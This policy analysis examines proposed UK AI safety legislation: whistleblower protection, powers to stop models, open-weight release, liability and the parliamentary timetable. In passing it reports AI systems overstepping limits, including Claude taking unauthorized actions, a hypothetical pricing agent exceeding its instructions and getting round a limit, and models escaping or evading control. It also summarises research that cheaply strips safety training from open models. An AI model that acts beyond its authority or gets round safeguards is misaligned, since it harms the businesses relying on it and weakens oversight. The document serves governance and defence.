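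California's SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risk, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who happened to discover that a system had escaped might not qualify. Britain already protects a much wider range of workers, and would narrow that protection if it copied California's definition of who qualifies as well as its focus on catastrophic risk.

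The number of disclosures would be a poor measure of whether gap X had closed, because few disclosures could mean that developers were safe or that staff were afraid to speak. An anonymous survey of developers' British staff would be more informative. The questions could cover whether they knew whom to tell, whether they had held back a concern in the past year, and what had happened to colleagues who spoke up. After each serious incident, investigators could also ask who had known beforehand and why they had not told anyone outside.

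## Power to stop a model, and models that cannot be recalled

If British officials learned from an incident report or a whistleblower that a model was dangerous, they could warn the public and press the developer to withdraw it, but no AI safety law would let them order its withdrawal. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists this lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as gap VII. Gap VIII is the weakness of safeguards for irreversible release, mainly the publication of a model's weights. The committee wants the government to close both gaps with a "Power to stop" and "Stronger safeguards for irreversible release". It does not say in its summary what would trigger an order, or what a developer would have to do before publishing weights.

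The committee reportedly wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, to have the power to stop a model. The regulator could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, withdraw a service already on sale, and require a new assessment after a material change. The new assessment would catch a model that became more dangerous after passing its first one.

Existing law can stop an AI service, but only for reasons other than the danger the model poses. For example, the Information Commissioner can order a company to stop misusing personal data. The Commissioner could not make such an order against a model that handled personal data lawfully, even if it helped users attack power stations.

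### One body or two

The main reason to keep the two bodies apart is the committee's concern for AISI's voluntary access to models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends that AISI become an independent technical body and stay out of regulation. ControlAI, a campaign group, instead proposes making AISI the independent regulator.

If AISI passed every worrying result to the regulator, developers would have as much reason to be guarded with it as if it were the regulator. If it kept the results to itself, the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew to be dangerous. A Bill could separate AISI's voluntary research from regulatory testing. The research would stay confidential unless it revealed an imminent danger, and the regulator would use its own statutory powers to commission the tests behind its decisions. AISI might carry out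 both, but developers would know in advance which rules applied.

Separation may not reassure the companies anyway. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

A single body would not need to hand over to another in an emergency. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency both assesses medicines and suspends their licences, and drug companies cooperate because they cannot sell without a licence. If Parliament closed gap II by making access compulsory, AISI would depend less on goodwill. That would weaken the case for two bodies but not remove it, because companies can volunteer early warnings and research ideas that no statute would require.

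Parliament could also give the job to an existing regulator. Ofcom has enforced rules against foreign technology companies but has little experience of frontier models. Using Ofcom might not save much time. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its first duties on illegal content took effect 17 months later, in March 2025. A new body would probably take longer, so the Bill could let a minister issue emergency orders until the regulator was ready.

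The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. One body could do both jobs, but a regulator that also handled biased recruitment software might have few specialists to spare for the handful of models that could cause a disaster.

### The American order of June 2026

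The United States has already stopped frontier models by using export controls, which are meant to limit the technology that foreigners can obtain. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

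Agencies within the same department had tested one of the models, Claude Fable, and approved it for launch days before its release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The dispute was about how easily users could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had earlier judged Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, too great a cyber risk to release publicly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if users could easily defeat the safeguards, Fable might pose the kind of national security risk that would lead a government to intervene with any other technology.

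Anthropic objected that rival systems, including OpenAI's, had the same capability. Security experts told The Irish Times that a fix would take weeks and that new weaknesses might still appear. A week into the withdrawal, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that no filter could separate offensive from defensive requests so finely, because both require the same skill. In his view, Anthropic could either let similar requests through or remove much of Fable's coding ability.

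Fable and its rivals could have been equally dangerous, in which case an order against one company would have sent its users to another without making anyone safer. A British regulator should therefore have to run the same test on comparable models before making a lasting order. It should also have to tell the developer what to do to have the order lifted. If no fix is possible, the regulator should say so and defend a ban.

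The order also showed how little control Britain has over its supply of AI, because it blocked access by foreigners and nobody in London could appeal. A group of MPs cited the American restrictions as a warning about relying on allies for critical technology, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*.

### What Anthropic paused in November

Five months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment", according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest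 AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident had prompted the delay.

Amodei disclosed two other decisions, which Johnson (2026) quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had paused the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay applies to training, although some press accounts described it as a delay to a release. Customers kept every model they already had.

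Anthropic's earlier pause of some AI training did follow incidents, in which Claude took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job.

These episodes suggest that a developer can stop training for a stated reason and name the conditions for resuming. But Anthropic chose the conditions and will decide whether it has met them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legislation on risk assessment, testing and the pace of development. Ortutay reports that the legislation would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Amodei suggested that a US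 federal body could decide when a pause was warranted.

Anthropic also proposes to limit how quickly one model can help build the next. Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model is used this way, and Anthropic will try 14 days itself, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A British power limited to public release could not impose such a wait, because the company would be using the model internally.

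Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. A company that pauses alone therefore gives up much of its lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though a newly listed share can move for many reasons.

A US power to impose pauses would protect British people from more dangers than a British one could, because it would apply where most of the training happens. David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked whether the Foreign Secretary had discussed such a power, or Anthropic's pause, with the Americans. The government replied that there were regular talks about AI but did not say whether either subject had come up.

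### Drafting an order

British workplace inspectors already have a stop power that Parliament could copy. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector who believes that an activity risks serious personal injury can issue a prohibition notice, which can halt the activity at once. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but the notice normally stays in force during the appeal. Ignoring the notice can lead to an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison.

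An AI regulator could have an emergency order for urgent cases and a full order for after an investigation. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Choice | Emergency order | Full order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An escape, a safeguard that has failed, or refusal to let testers in | A breach of a legal risk threshold, or no adequate safety case |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable grounds to suspect | More likely than not |
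| Who decides | Two senior officials | A panel that did not run the investigation |
| Speed | Hours, with expiry after 21 days unless renewed | About two months |
| Appeal | A judge can lift it within days | A tribunal looks at the evidence afresh |
| Penalty for disobeying | Daily fines linked to worldwide revenue | The same, with prosecution of directors who knowingly ignore it |

The standard of proof should apply to facts about the model, such as whether its safeguards fail, because a regulator that had to show a disaster was more likely than not could almost never act.

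Ministers would already set the risk thresholds. If they also decided each case, a company could try to win a favourable ruling by offering to build a data centre.

The regulator has to be able to use the emergency power quickly because AI agents can do damage within hours. Much of the attack on Hugging Face in July took place within 13 hours. But suddenly withdrawing a model can also cause harm if a hospital or a bank relies on it. The regulator should be able to order narrower measures, such as switching off a model's ability to act on other computers, or stopping sales to new customers while existing ones find a replacement.

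Fines have to be large enough to matter. Anthropic's flotation in November raised $81 billion, which is 81,000 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and an AI law could use the same formula.

The government could check whether gap VII had closed by running an unannounced exercise each year and timing how long it took to get from the first evidence to a signed order, and then to a blocked service. The number of real orders would be a weaker measure, because a regulator might issue none either because developers were careful or because it feared losing in court.

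### What an order could reach

#### A model on British servers

A regulator would have the most control over a model that runs in a British data centre. It could serve the order on the developer and on the data centre's operator, send inspectors to confirm that the machines had stopped, and ask a court to punish anyone who restarted them. It could halt a training run in the same way. But the developer may have another copy abroad. To stop the developer from serving British customers from Ireland, for example, the order would have to ban supply to Britain wherever the servers were.

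#### An American model reached over the internet

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT, made changes and restored the service about four weeks later. So a national order can work on an American developer that wants to keep its customers. But the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians used tools for bypassing online blocks more during the ban.

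A British order would have a similar weakness, because a determined criminal could get around it by pretending to be in another country. Banks and government departments would obey it, and it would keep an unreliable agent out of British companies' systems. It would not stop the model from escaping its developer's control in California.

If an American developer refused to obey, a regulator could fine its British subsidiary or ask a court to order payment companies, app stores and internet providers to cut it off. Ofcom can already seek such court orders against online services. Fines alone can fail. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information, and 4chan, which was already suing Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic would find an order much harder to ignore because they have staff, offices and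 large customers in London.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, thinks losing access to AI models is the larger danger. On 6 December he told the BBC that legislation could mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models", Constantin reports. He also said it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away", according to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

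Reynolds is right that a British order cannot remove the risk from a model that runs elsewhere. The fear of losing access to models is a better objection to costly duties on every release than to a stop power, which puts little burden on a careful developer until somebody uses it. A company might still stay away if it thought the power was unpredictable, so clear triggers and a quick appeal would be fairer and would help to keep models in Britain.

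#### A Chinese open-weight model already downloaded

Italy also tried something similar in January 2025, when its data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the weights of its R1 model stayed on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them.

A British order could forbid cloud companies to host the model for British customers, require websites to stop offering the download in Britain, and ban public bodies from using it. These measures would affect most commercial use, since running a very large model well takes a server with several specialised chips. But the regulator could not find every private copy, and the developer could not delete them.

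### Why published weights stay published

A model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Each copy works as well as the original and needs no connection to the developer. The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake for every user at once by changing what runs on its servers. Because the weights of an open model are already public, its developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it.

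Users can also remove the safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Meta model with less than $200 of further training, and the model kept its general abilities. Anyone assessing an open-weight model should therefore assume that criminals will have a version without safeguards.

A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI and AISI, tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models with safeguards added afterwards, and filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous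 information included in the prompt. Filtering is also harder for cyber-attacks, because programming and hacking require much of the same knowledge.

A Bill could also require developers to release models in stages. A developer would first offer a model from its own servers for several months, while it could still withdraw the model, and publish the weights only if testers and real users had found no serious problem. Before publication, the regulator would give the weights to a team with the time and money to remove the safeguards. The regulator would then compare the modified model with existing open models, because banning a model that adds nothing to what criminals can already download would have drawbacks and no benefit.

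These duties could bind developers that do business in Britain, but would have little effect on a Chinese laboratory with no British office. Britain would have to prepare for the release of that laboratory's models instead of preventing it. AISI's comparison of cyber capabilities put open models four to seven months behind closed ones. When testers find a dangerous new skill in a closed model, hospitals and water companies therefore have perhaps that long to fix the weaknesses it exploits before an open model acquires it.

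The same limit applies to orders against closed models. Stopping one because of its hacking ability may give defenders a few months before an open model has the same ability, but the delay helps only if they use it.

AISI could test whether gap VIII had closed by stripping the safeguards from each covered open model soon after publication and comparing what it found with the assessment made beforehand. If the published models could regularly do things the assessments had ruled out, the checks would be too weak.

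### The case for open models

Restricting open models has costs. In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned the government not to let exaggerated predictions of an AI apocalypse lead it to "close down open-source AI development" or exclude smaller companies, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt's AI apocalypse fears 'put UK tech goldrush at risk'*. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported that the committee also worried that a few large firms would gain control of the market and influence over its regulators.

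Open weights reduce that control. A start-up can build on a free model without asking a competitor's permission or paying its fees. Researchers can study the inside of an open model and repeat one another's experiments, which is much harder when a company can change or withdraw the model overnight. This makes both filtering and the removal of safeguards easier to study.

The argument about independence became stronger in June. The US government could cut foreigners off from Fable, but neither it nor the Chinese government can take a downloaded model away from a British hospital. A useful downloaded model is a secure supply for the same reason that a dangerous one cannot be recalled.

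That security covers only the version the hospital already has. The hospital would still depend on a foreign developer for the next version, and would have to find and repair faults itself or pay someone else to. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that foreign systems could become widely embedded in the economy because Chinese open models are cheap, and a hidden flaw in a popular model would then affect many organisations at once.

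Most of the benefits of openness also come from models well below the frontier. A start-up building a tool for accountants rarely needs a model that can hack into a power station. A Bill could let developers publish freely below a capability threshold and impose the staged release only above it. The Lords committee's warning would still apply to Parliament's choice of threshold. If it were too low, small British developers would face the cost of a full assessment while their customers could download a similar Chinese model for free.

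## Liability, a duty to prevent harm, and rights to redress

Fines go to the state, so a regulator could punish a developer heavily without compensating anyone its model had harmed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms" as gap IX and wants the government to close it. Three of its five approaches also deal with harm: a duty on developers to prevent it, a framework of digital rights, and criminal penalties for misuse. The committee says each has limits on its own. Its summary leaves the main choices open, including who should pay when an AI system causes a loss and how much the victim should have to prove.

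Some lawyers doubt that Britain needs a new liability law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement concluding that English law can largely deal with accidental harm from AI without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the statement is not binding. The taskforce expects judges to adapt existing doctrines step by step, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports. But judges can do that only when somebody brings a case, and even well-settled law can leave a victim without redress.

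### How a victim would sue today

A contract often decides who bears a loss, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* points out. Without one, the victim usually has to rely on negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused foreseeable harm. An AI system has no legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, so the victim has to find a person or company whose carelessness caused the harm.

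Negligence is easy enough to prove if a doctor copies a wrong dose from an AI system without checking it. It is harder to prove if the doctor had good reason to trust the system and the fault lay in the model. CMS's *UKJT consultation* lists the taskforce's three features of AI: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited control by the user. These features also make negligence difficult to prove. A developer can argue that nobody could have predicted the output. The victim normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness, yet the same prompt may produce a different answer when an expert witness tries it. By then the developer may have withdrawn the model, and the defendants hold most of the logs.

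The taskforce's final statement covers causation and "non-delegable" duties in more detail, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). A hospital with such a duty remains responsible for a patient's treatment even if a contractor provides it. Such a duty could help patients but would do little for most businesses.

Negligence also rarely covers purely financial loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property. Judges worry that one mistake could otherwise lead to claims from thousands of people. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the 2025 hack of Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. A software supplier whose carelessness allowed such a hack could never pay everyone affected. The main exception is for a defendant that took responsibility for the victim's finances, for example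 by giving advice it knew the victim would rely on.

#### Product liability

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets consumers claim for injury and some property damage without proving that the producer was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so a court might accept a claim over faulty software inside an insulin pump but reject one over the same software on a website.

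A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally have a right to expect. That test is easy to apply to a kettle, but nobody has settled what people can expect from a chatbot that warns them it makes mistakes. Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, argues that AI products don't fit the test because they show "behavior" instead of having a fixed condition. She adds, in the abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026), that American courts have treated the same gambling app as a product in one state but not in another.

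#### Data protection

Of the three, data protection law places the lightest burden of proof on claimants. Someone who suffers financial loss or distress because a company broke the rules on personal data can claim compensation, and the company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. People can also contest a significant decision made entirely by a machine, such as a loan refusal, and ask for a human to review it.

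But the law protects only living individuals, not companies, and only where somebody misused their data. Small claims are also hard to combine. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, partly because each would have had to show individual damage. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, is reviewing whether consumers should have a new way to sue as a group, according to Mondaq's *The Law Commission of England & Wales announces a review*. Any change is probably years away.

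### What the Law Commission would change

The Law Commission's consultation on product liability runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow in late 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists the main proposals. Software and AI systems would count as products even if a company supplied them only online. If a claimant faced exceptional difficulty with the evidence, a court could presume a defect unless the producer disproved it. Victims could also claim for lost or corrupted data, and could claim against new kinds of defendant, including a foreign producer's authorised representative in the UK.

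These changes would fix the clearest weakness in the 1987 Act and ease the problem of proof. But the proposals keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products. One of these protects a producer if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. A frontier developer could use this defence whenever a model did something new and unexpected, the kind of failure that worries the committee most. Parliament could remove the defence for covered models, because a developer that releases a system it does not fully understand is better placed than its customers to bear that risk.

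EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to implement similar reforms, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*. Martin reports that the EU reforms extend strict liability to software, including defects caused by missing security updates. In its October budget, the UK government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Sheridan (2026) argues in *Tightening the net* that the proposed product safety reforms may also let victims of unsafe products sue under section 41 of the 1987 Act without proving fault.

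An AI Safety and Security Bill could therefore reach Parliament before the Law Commission finishes its project. The Bill would do better to leave ordinary product claims to the Commission and deal with what the project does not cover, including most financial losses suffered by businesses.

### A furniture maker loses £40,000

Suppose a small furniture maker in Leeds pays a marketing agency to run its online shop. The agency uses an AI agent that a British software company built on an American developer's model. The agency tells the AI agent to clear some old stock, but overnight the AI agent also sells £80,000 of new furniture at half price. Customers could reasonably have taken this for a sale, so the furniture maker has to honour the orders and loses £40,000.

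The furniture maker's best claim today is against the agency, which deployed the agent. Their contract requires the agency to use reasonable care and skill, and a court might well find it careless to let an agent change prices without a limit. The taskforce found that businesses remain responsible for false information from their chatbots, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, and the same reasoning should apply to businesses whose agents set prices. But if the agency had set a sensible limit and the agent got round it, the furniture maker might fail to prove carelessness.

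The affected company has no contract with the software company or the developer, and its loss is purely financial, so a negligence claim against either would probably fail. Legal IT Insider reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm caused by products that others build on those models. Suing the developer could mean asking an English court for permission to serve the claim in California. Neither of the other routes applies, because the loss involves no injury or private property, and a company has no data protection rights of its own.

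If the agency pays, it can try to recover the money from the software company. Suppose its contract for the agent costs £500 a month and caps the company's liability at one year's fees. The agency could recover at most £6,000 and would lose the other £34,000, even if the fault lay entirely in the model. A court can strike down some unreasonable caps, but usually not in a contract governed by foreign law, and the software company's contract with the developer may be one of those.

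| Rule | Agency (deployer) | Software company (integrator) | American developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law today | Liable if careless, up to any valid cap | Probably not liable to the furniture maker | Probably not liable, and harder to sue |
| Strict liability that covers financial loss | Liable only if the law includes deployers | Liable if the agent was defective | Liable if the model was defective |
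| Reversed burden of proof | Must prove that it took care | Must prove that it took care, if it owed a duty | Must prove that it took care, if it owed a duty |
| Compulsory insurance with no-fault payment | Its insurer pays first | The insurer may claim from it | The insurer may claim from it |

Strict liability would help the furniture maker only if it covered financial loss, which the Law Commission's main proposals do not include. The furniture maker would also have to show where the defect was. Under the 1987 Act, the maker of a component is not liable if the defect lay wholly in the design of the finished product. The developer would say that the software company should have built in a price limit, and the software company would say that the model ignored one.

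Reversing the burden of proof would give all three companies a reason to keep good logs. But it would not create a duty where none exists, and if each company could show that it had been careful, the furniture maker would still get nothing.

Compulsory insurance works best alongside a rule that the insurer pays without proof of fault. Britain already has such a rule for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash and can then claim from whoever was responsible. Unlike a furniture maker, an insurer has lawyers and engineers to argue with an AI developer. To make this work for AI, a Bill would also have to stop developers from using contract terms to cap insurers' claims at a trivial sum.

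AI is difficult to insure because one faulty model can harm all its users at once. If 10,000 shops each lost £40,000 on the same night, the claims would come to £400 million. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) says that a good liability regime helps insurers to price the risks of new technologies, but insurers have little history to use in pricing AI. A Bill could start with a low limit on each claim and raise it as insurers learned more.

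None of these rules would be adequate for a catastrophe in which damages exceeded the developer's assets, because the developer could not pay the excess and the threat of owing it would add no deterrent. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 deals with a similar problem by making the operator of a nuclear site liable without fault, up to a limit, and requiring it to have insurance or other funds to pay. Parliament could do the same for frontier developers, but the public would bear any loss above the limit, so liability could not replace safety checks.

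The government could check whether gap IX had closed by sampling reported incidents each year and asking the victims how much they lost, how much they recovered and how long it took. It could also trace what share of the money ultimately came from the company at fault. Counting court cases would show much less, because companies settle many claims privately and most victims never sue.

### A general duty or a list of rules

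A general duty requires a company to prevent harm but lets it choose how, whereas a specific rule requires a particular action, such as reporting an escape within 72 hours. No rule in force in June 2026 required OpenAI to stop its evaluation after the alert on the 27th. Under a general duty, a regulator could have asked whether stopping was a reasonable precaution, even if nobody drafting the law had foreseen that situation.

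#### What the Health and Safety at Work Act warns of

In 1972 a committee led by Lord Robens found that British safety law had become a mass of detailed rules that encouraged employers to leave safety to inspectors. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 instead required employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Accidents at work killed 651 employees in 1974 and fewer than 150 workers a year in recent years. The decline of mining and heavy industry explains part of that fall.

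The duty depends on people being able to compare the cost of a precaution with the risk. A factory inspector can do that for a machine guard, but an AI inspector often could not, because there would be no comparable records or agreed precaution to go by. A developer could also reasonably complain that it did not know what the law required. A code of practice would help both inspectors and developers.

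The 1974 Act also gives an injured worker no right to sue for a breach of its general duties, so the worker has to bring an ordinary negligence claim. If Parliament copied that Act, a developer that broke its duty to prevent harm could be fined without the furniture maker recovering its £40,000 loss. The Bill would need to specify whether victims could sue for a breach, and for which losses.

#### What the Online Safety Act warns of

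The Online Safety Act 2023 began as a 2019 government white paper, which proposed that online companies owe their users a single, general duty of care. By the time the Act became law, Parliament had split this into separate duties for different services and types of content, and the Act had more than 200 sections. A company that takes the measures in Ofcom's codes counts as complying with the relevant duties, so it has little legal reason to deal with a danger the codes don't cover.

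The Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with one another, and some chatbots are neither. ChatGPT had been public for almost a year when the Act became law, so the Act's coverage was out of date from the start. A minister later told MPs that the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

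In the same exchange, Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's pre-release testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. Unlike pre-release testing, a duty to prevent harm would continue after release and could require a developer to act once such images appeared.

The committee's proposed duty would fall on developers, so in the Leeds example it would cover the American company but not the agency that let the agent set prices. A general duty on everyone in the chain, with specific rules on testing, containment and reporting for frontier developers, would cover more of the ways things go wrong. Courts could also enforce the specific rules while the meaning of the general duty was still unclear.

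### Criminalising misuse

Most of the worst uses of AI are already crimes. Using a model to break into a hospital's computers is an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and using one to develop a biological weapon can lead to life in prison. The Act also covers people who make or supply a program intending it to be used for hacking. A new offence would therefore add most if it applied earlier, for example to someone who removed a model's safeguards to help others commit serious crimes.

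Narayan told MPs in December 2025 that the government was creating an offence for AI models optimised for child sexual abuse. The law can target such a model itself because it has no legitimate use. An offence for general-purpose models would have to depend on the person's intent, since frontier models have many legitimate uses and testers can have good reason to use versions without safeguards.

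The need to prove intent would also limit the offence. Like existing hacking law, it might apply to no one after an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in, and it would do little about an anonymous criminal abroad. The committee's proposed duty on developers matters more in both cases.

### Digital rights and the wider human rights Bill

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a framework of digital rights, which would let people act for themselves without waiting for a regulator to investigate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already proposed much of what the framework could contain. Its September 2026 report argued that people often do not know when AI affects them. In the press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the joint committee called for companies to disclose when and how they use AI systems that could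 affect people significantly, and for stronger rules on automated decisions. It also said that having a human in the loop does not by itself make a decision meaningfully human. For example, a manager who spends two seconds approving each rejection contributes very little to the decision.

These rights would help a rejected job applicant more than they would protect the public from a dangerous frontier model. Nobody can complain about an attack that has not happened, and an explanation is little use after one. People would also need a cheap way to enforce their rights. The Financial Ombudsman Service can order banks to compensate individuals and small businesses without a court case. A similar service for AI could have helped the furniture maker if its remit included companies.

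The two committees' Bills would be quite different, but the committees agree on a good deal. Both want a new law, duties that companies cannot opt out of, a public body able to stop dangerous systems, and more responsibility for developers. Both also say that good rules need not hold back growth.

| | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Joint Committee on Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
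| Systems covered | Mainly frontier models | All AI, with lighter rules for low-risk uses |
| Harm in question | Mainly misuse, cyber-attacks and loss of control | Any serious harm to human rights, including discrimination |
| Who has duties | Mainly developers | Everyone in the supply chain, according to their role and the risk |
| Before release | Developers have safety evidence ready | High-risk systems need prior approval |
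| Regulator | A separate body with power to stop a model | A single body for all AI |

The two committees' supply-chain duties are fairly easy to combine. The human rights committee would require companies to take care when designing, developing or deploying AI, and suggests the EU AI Act as a starting point (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The other committee's rules for frontier models could be added as the strictest tier.

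Prior approval is harder to reconcile with a power to stop, because the developer bears the consequences of a slow regulator instead of the public. The human rights committee's approach is therefore safer but more likely to delay useful products, especially if it covers thousands of recruitment and medical tools as well as a few frontier models.

The sharpest conflict is over the most powerful systems. Rijo reports that the human rights committee would ban the development and supply of very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control. The committee gives artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples. A private member's bill described by the law firm Pinsent Masons would go further by allowing prison sentences for developing superintelligent AI, though such bills rarely become law.

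Under the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's thresholds and safety evidence, a developer could in principle get permission for a superintelligent model by showing that its safeguards worked. Those safeguards might not matter under a ban on any model *able* to evade control. A Bill combining both approaches would have to specify whether the ban applied to what a model could do without its safeguards or to the risk that remained with them, and who would make that judgement before training began.

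## How the proposal could become law and where the government stands

Any MP or peer can put forward a Bill, but one that sets up a regulator needs ministers' support because they control most of the time in the Commons and only a minister can ask the House to approve the spending. The government's formal reply to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is due on 18 January 2027. Ministers' statements so far suggest that a Bill is unlikely in the next session.

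### From a recommendation to a binding duty

The government normally responds to a committee's recommendations one by one. This committee asked for a Bill in the next session, so accepting the recommendation in full would mean committing to that session. Ministers often promise in such replies to legislate "when parliamentary time allows", which would not commit them to a date. The government may also miss the January deadline, as it did the human rights committee's.

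If ministers did want a Bill, they would first have to agree what to put in it. Burnham's AI Cabinet committee would probably settle the policy, while another Cabinet committee would decide whether the Bill got any parliamentary time. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) lists the cost of living, regional devolution and social care as the new prime minister's priorities, and the last two could each need a large Bill that would compete for that time. The break-up of the technology department is a further difficulty. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that they had still not decided where parts of the department would go.

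The current session opened in May 2026 and would end in about May 2027 if it runs for the usual length. But the previous session ran from July 2024 to spring 2026, and if this one lasts as long, the "next session" will not begin until 2028. A mention in the King's Speech also does not guarantee a Bill. In July 2024 the King announced that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful AI models, and no Bill followed.

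Specialist government lawyers, known as parliamentary counsel, write a Bill from a department's instructions. The instructions for this Bill would have to settle the thresholds, the regulator and the penalties, and ministers would probably consult on them first. If ministers waited until the reply deadline of 18 January to launch a twelve-week consultation, it would close on 12 April, about a month before a King's Speech in mid-May. That would leave little time to prepare a Bill for the start of the session.

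In each House, members debate a Bill's principles at second reading, go through it line by line in committee, and consider further changes before a final vote. Both Houses must agree on the text before the King gives Royal Assent, which makes the Bill an Act. Labour has a large Commons majority, and by convention the Lords do not vote down a Bill that carries out a manifesto promise, so the government could almost certainly pass this law if it wanted to.

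The timing is harder to predict. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 took just over six months from introduction to Royal Assent, and the Online Safety Act 2023 took 19 months. By convention, new duties take effect at least two months after Royal Assent. Duties that depend on regulations, codes and a working regulator take longer, and the first ones under the Online Safety Act took effect 17 months after Royal Assent. The table applies these intervals to a Bill introduced in June 2027.

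| Step | If it moved like the Automated Vehicles Act | If it moved like the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| King's Speech | May 2027 | May 2027 |
| Bill introduced | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| Royal Assent | December 2027 | January 2029 |
| First duties written into the Act itself | February 2028 | March 2029 |
| Duties that need regulations and a regulator | May 2029 | June 2030 |

On this timetable, no duty could bind a developer before February 2028. A simple duty to report escapes to an existing body could start then, but a system of safety cases and licensed auditors would take longer and might still be incomplete at the next general election, which must take place by August 2029. A new government could then decline to bring the unfinished parts into force, as successive governments have done with the Easter Act 1928.

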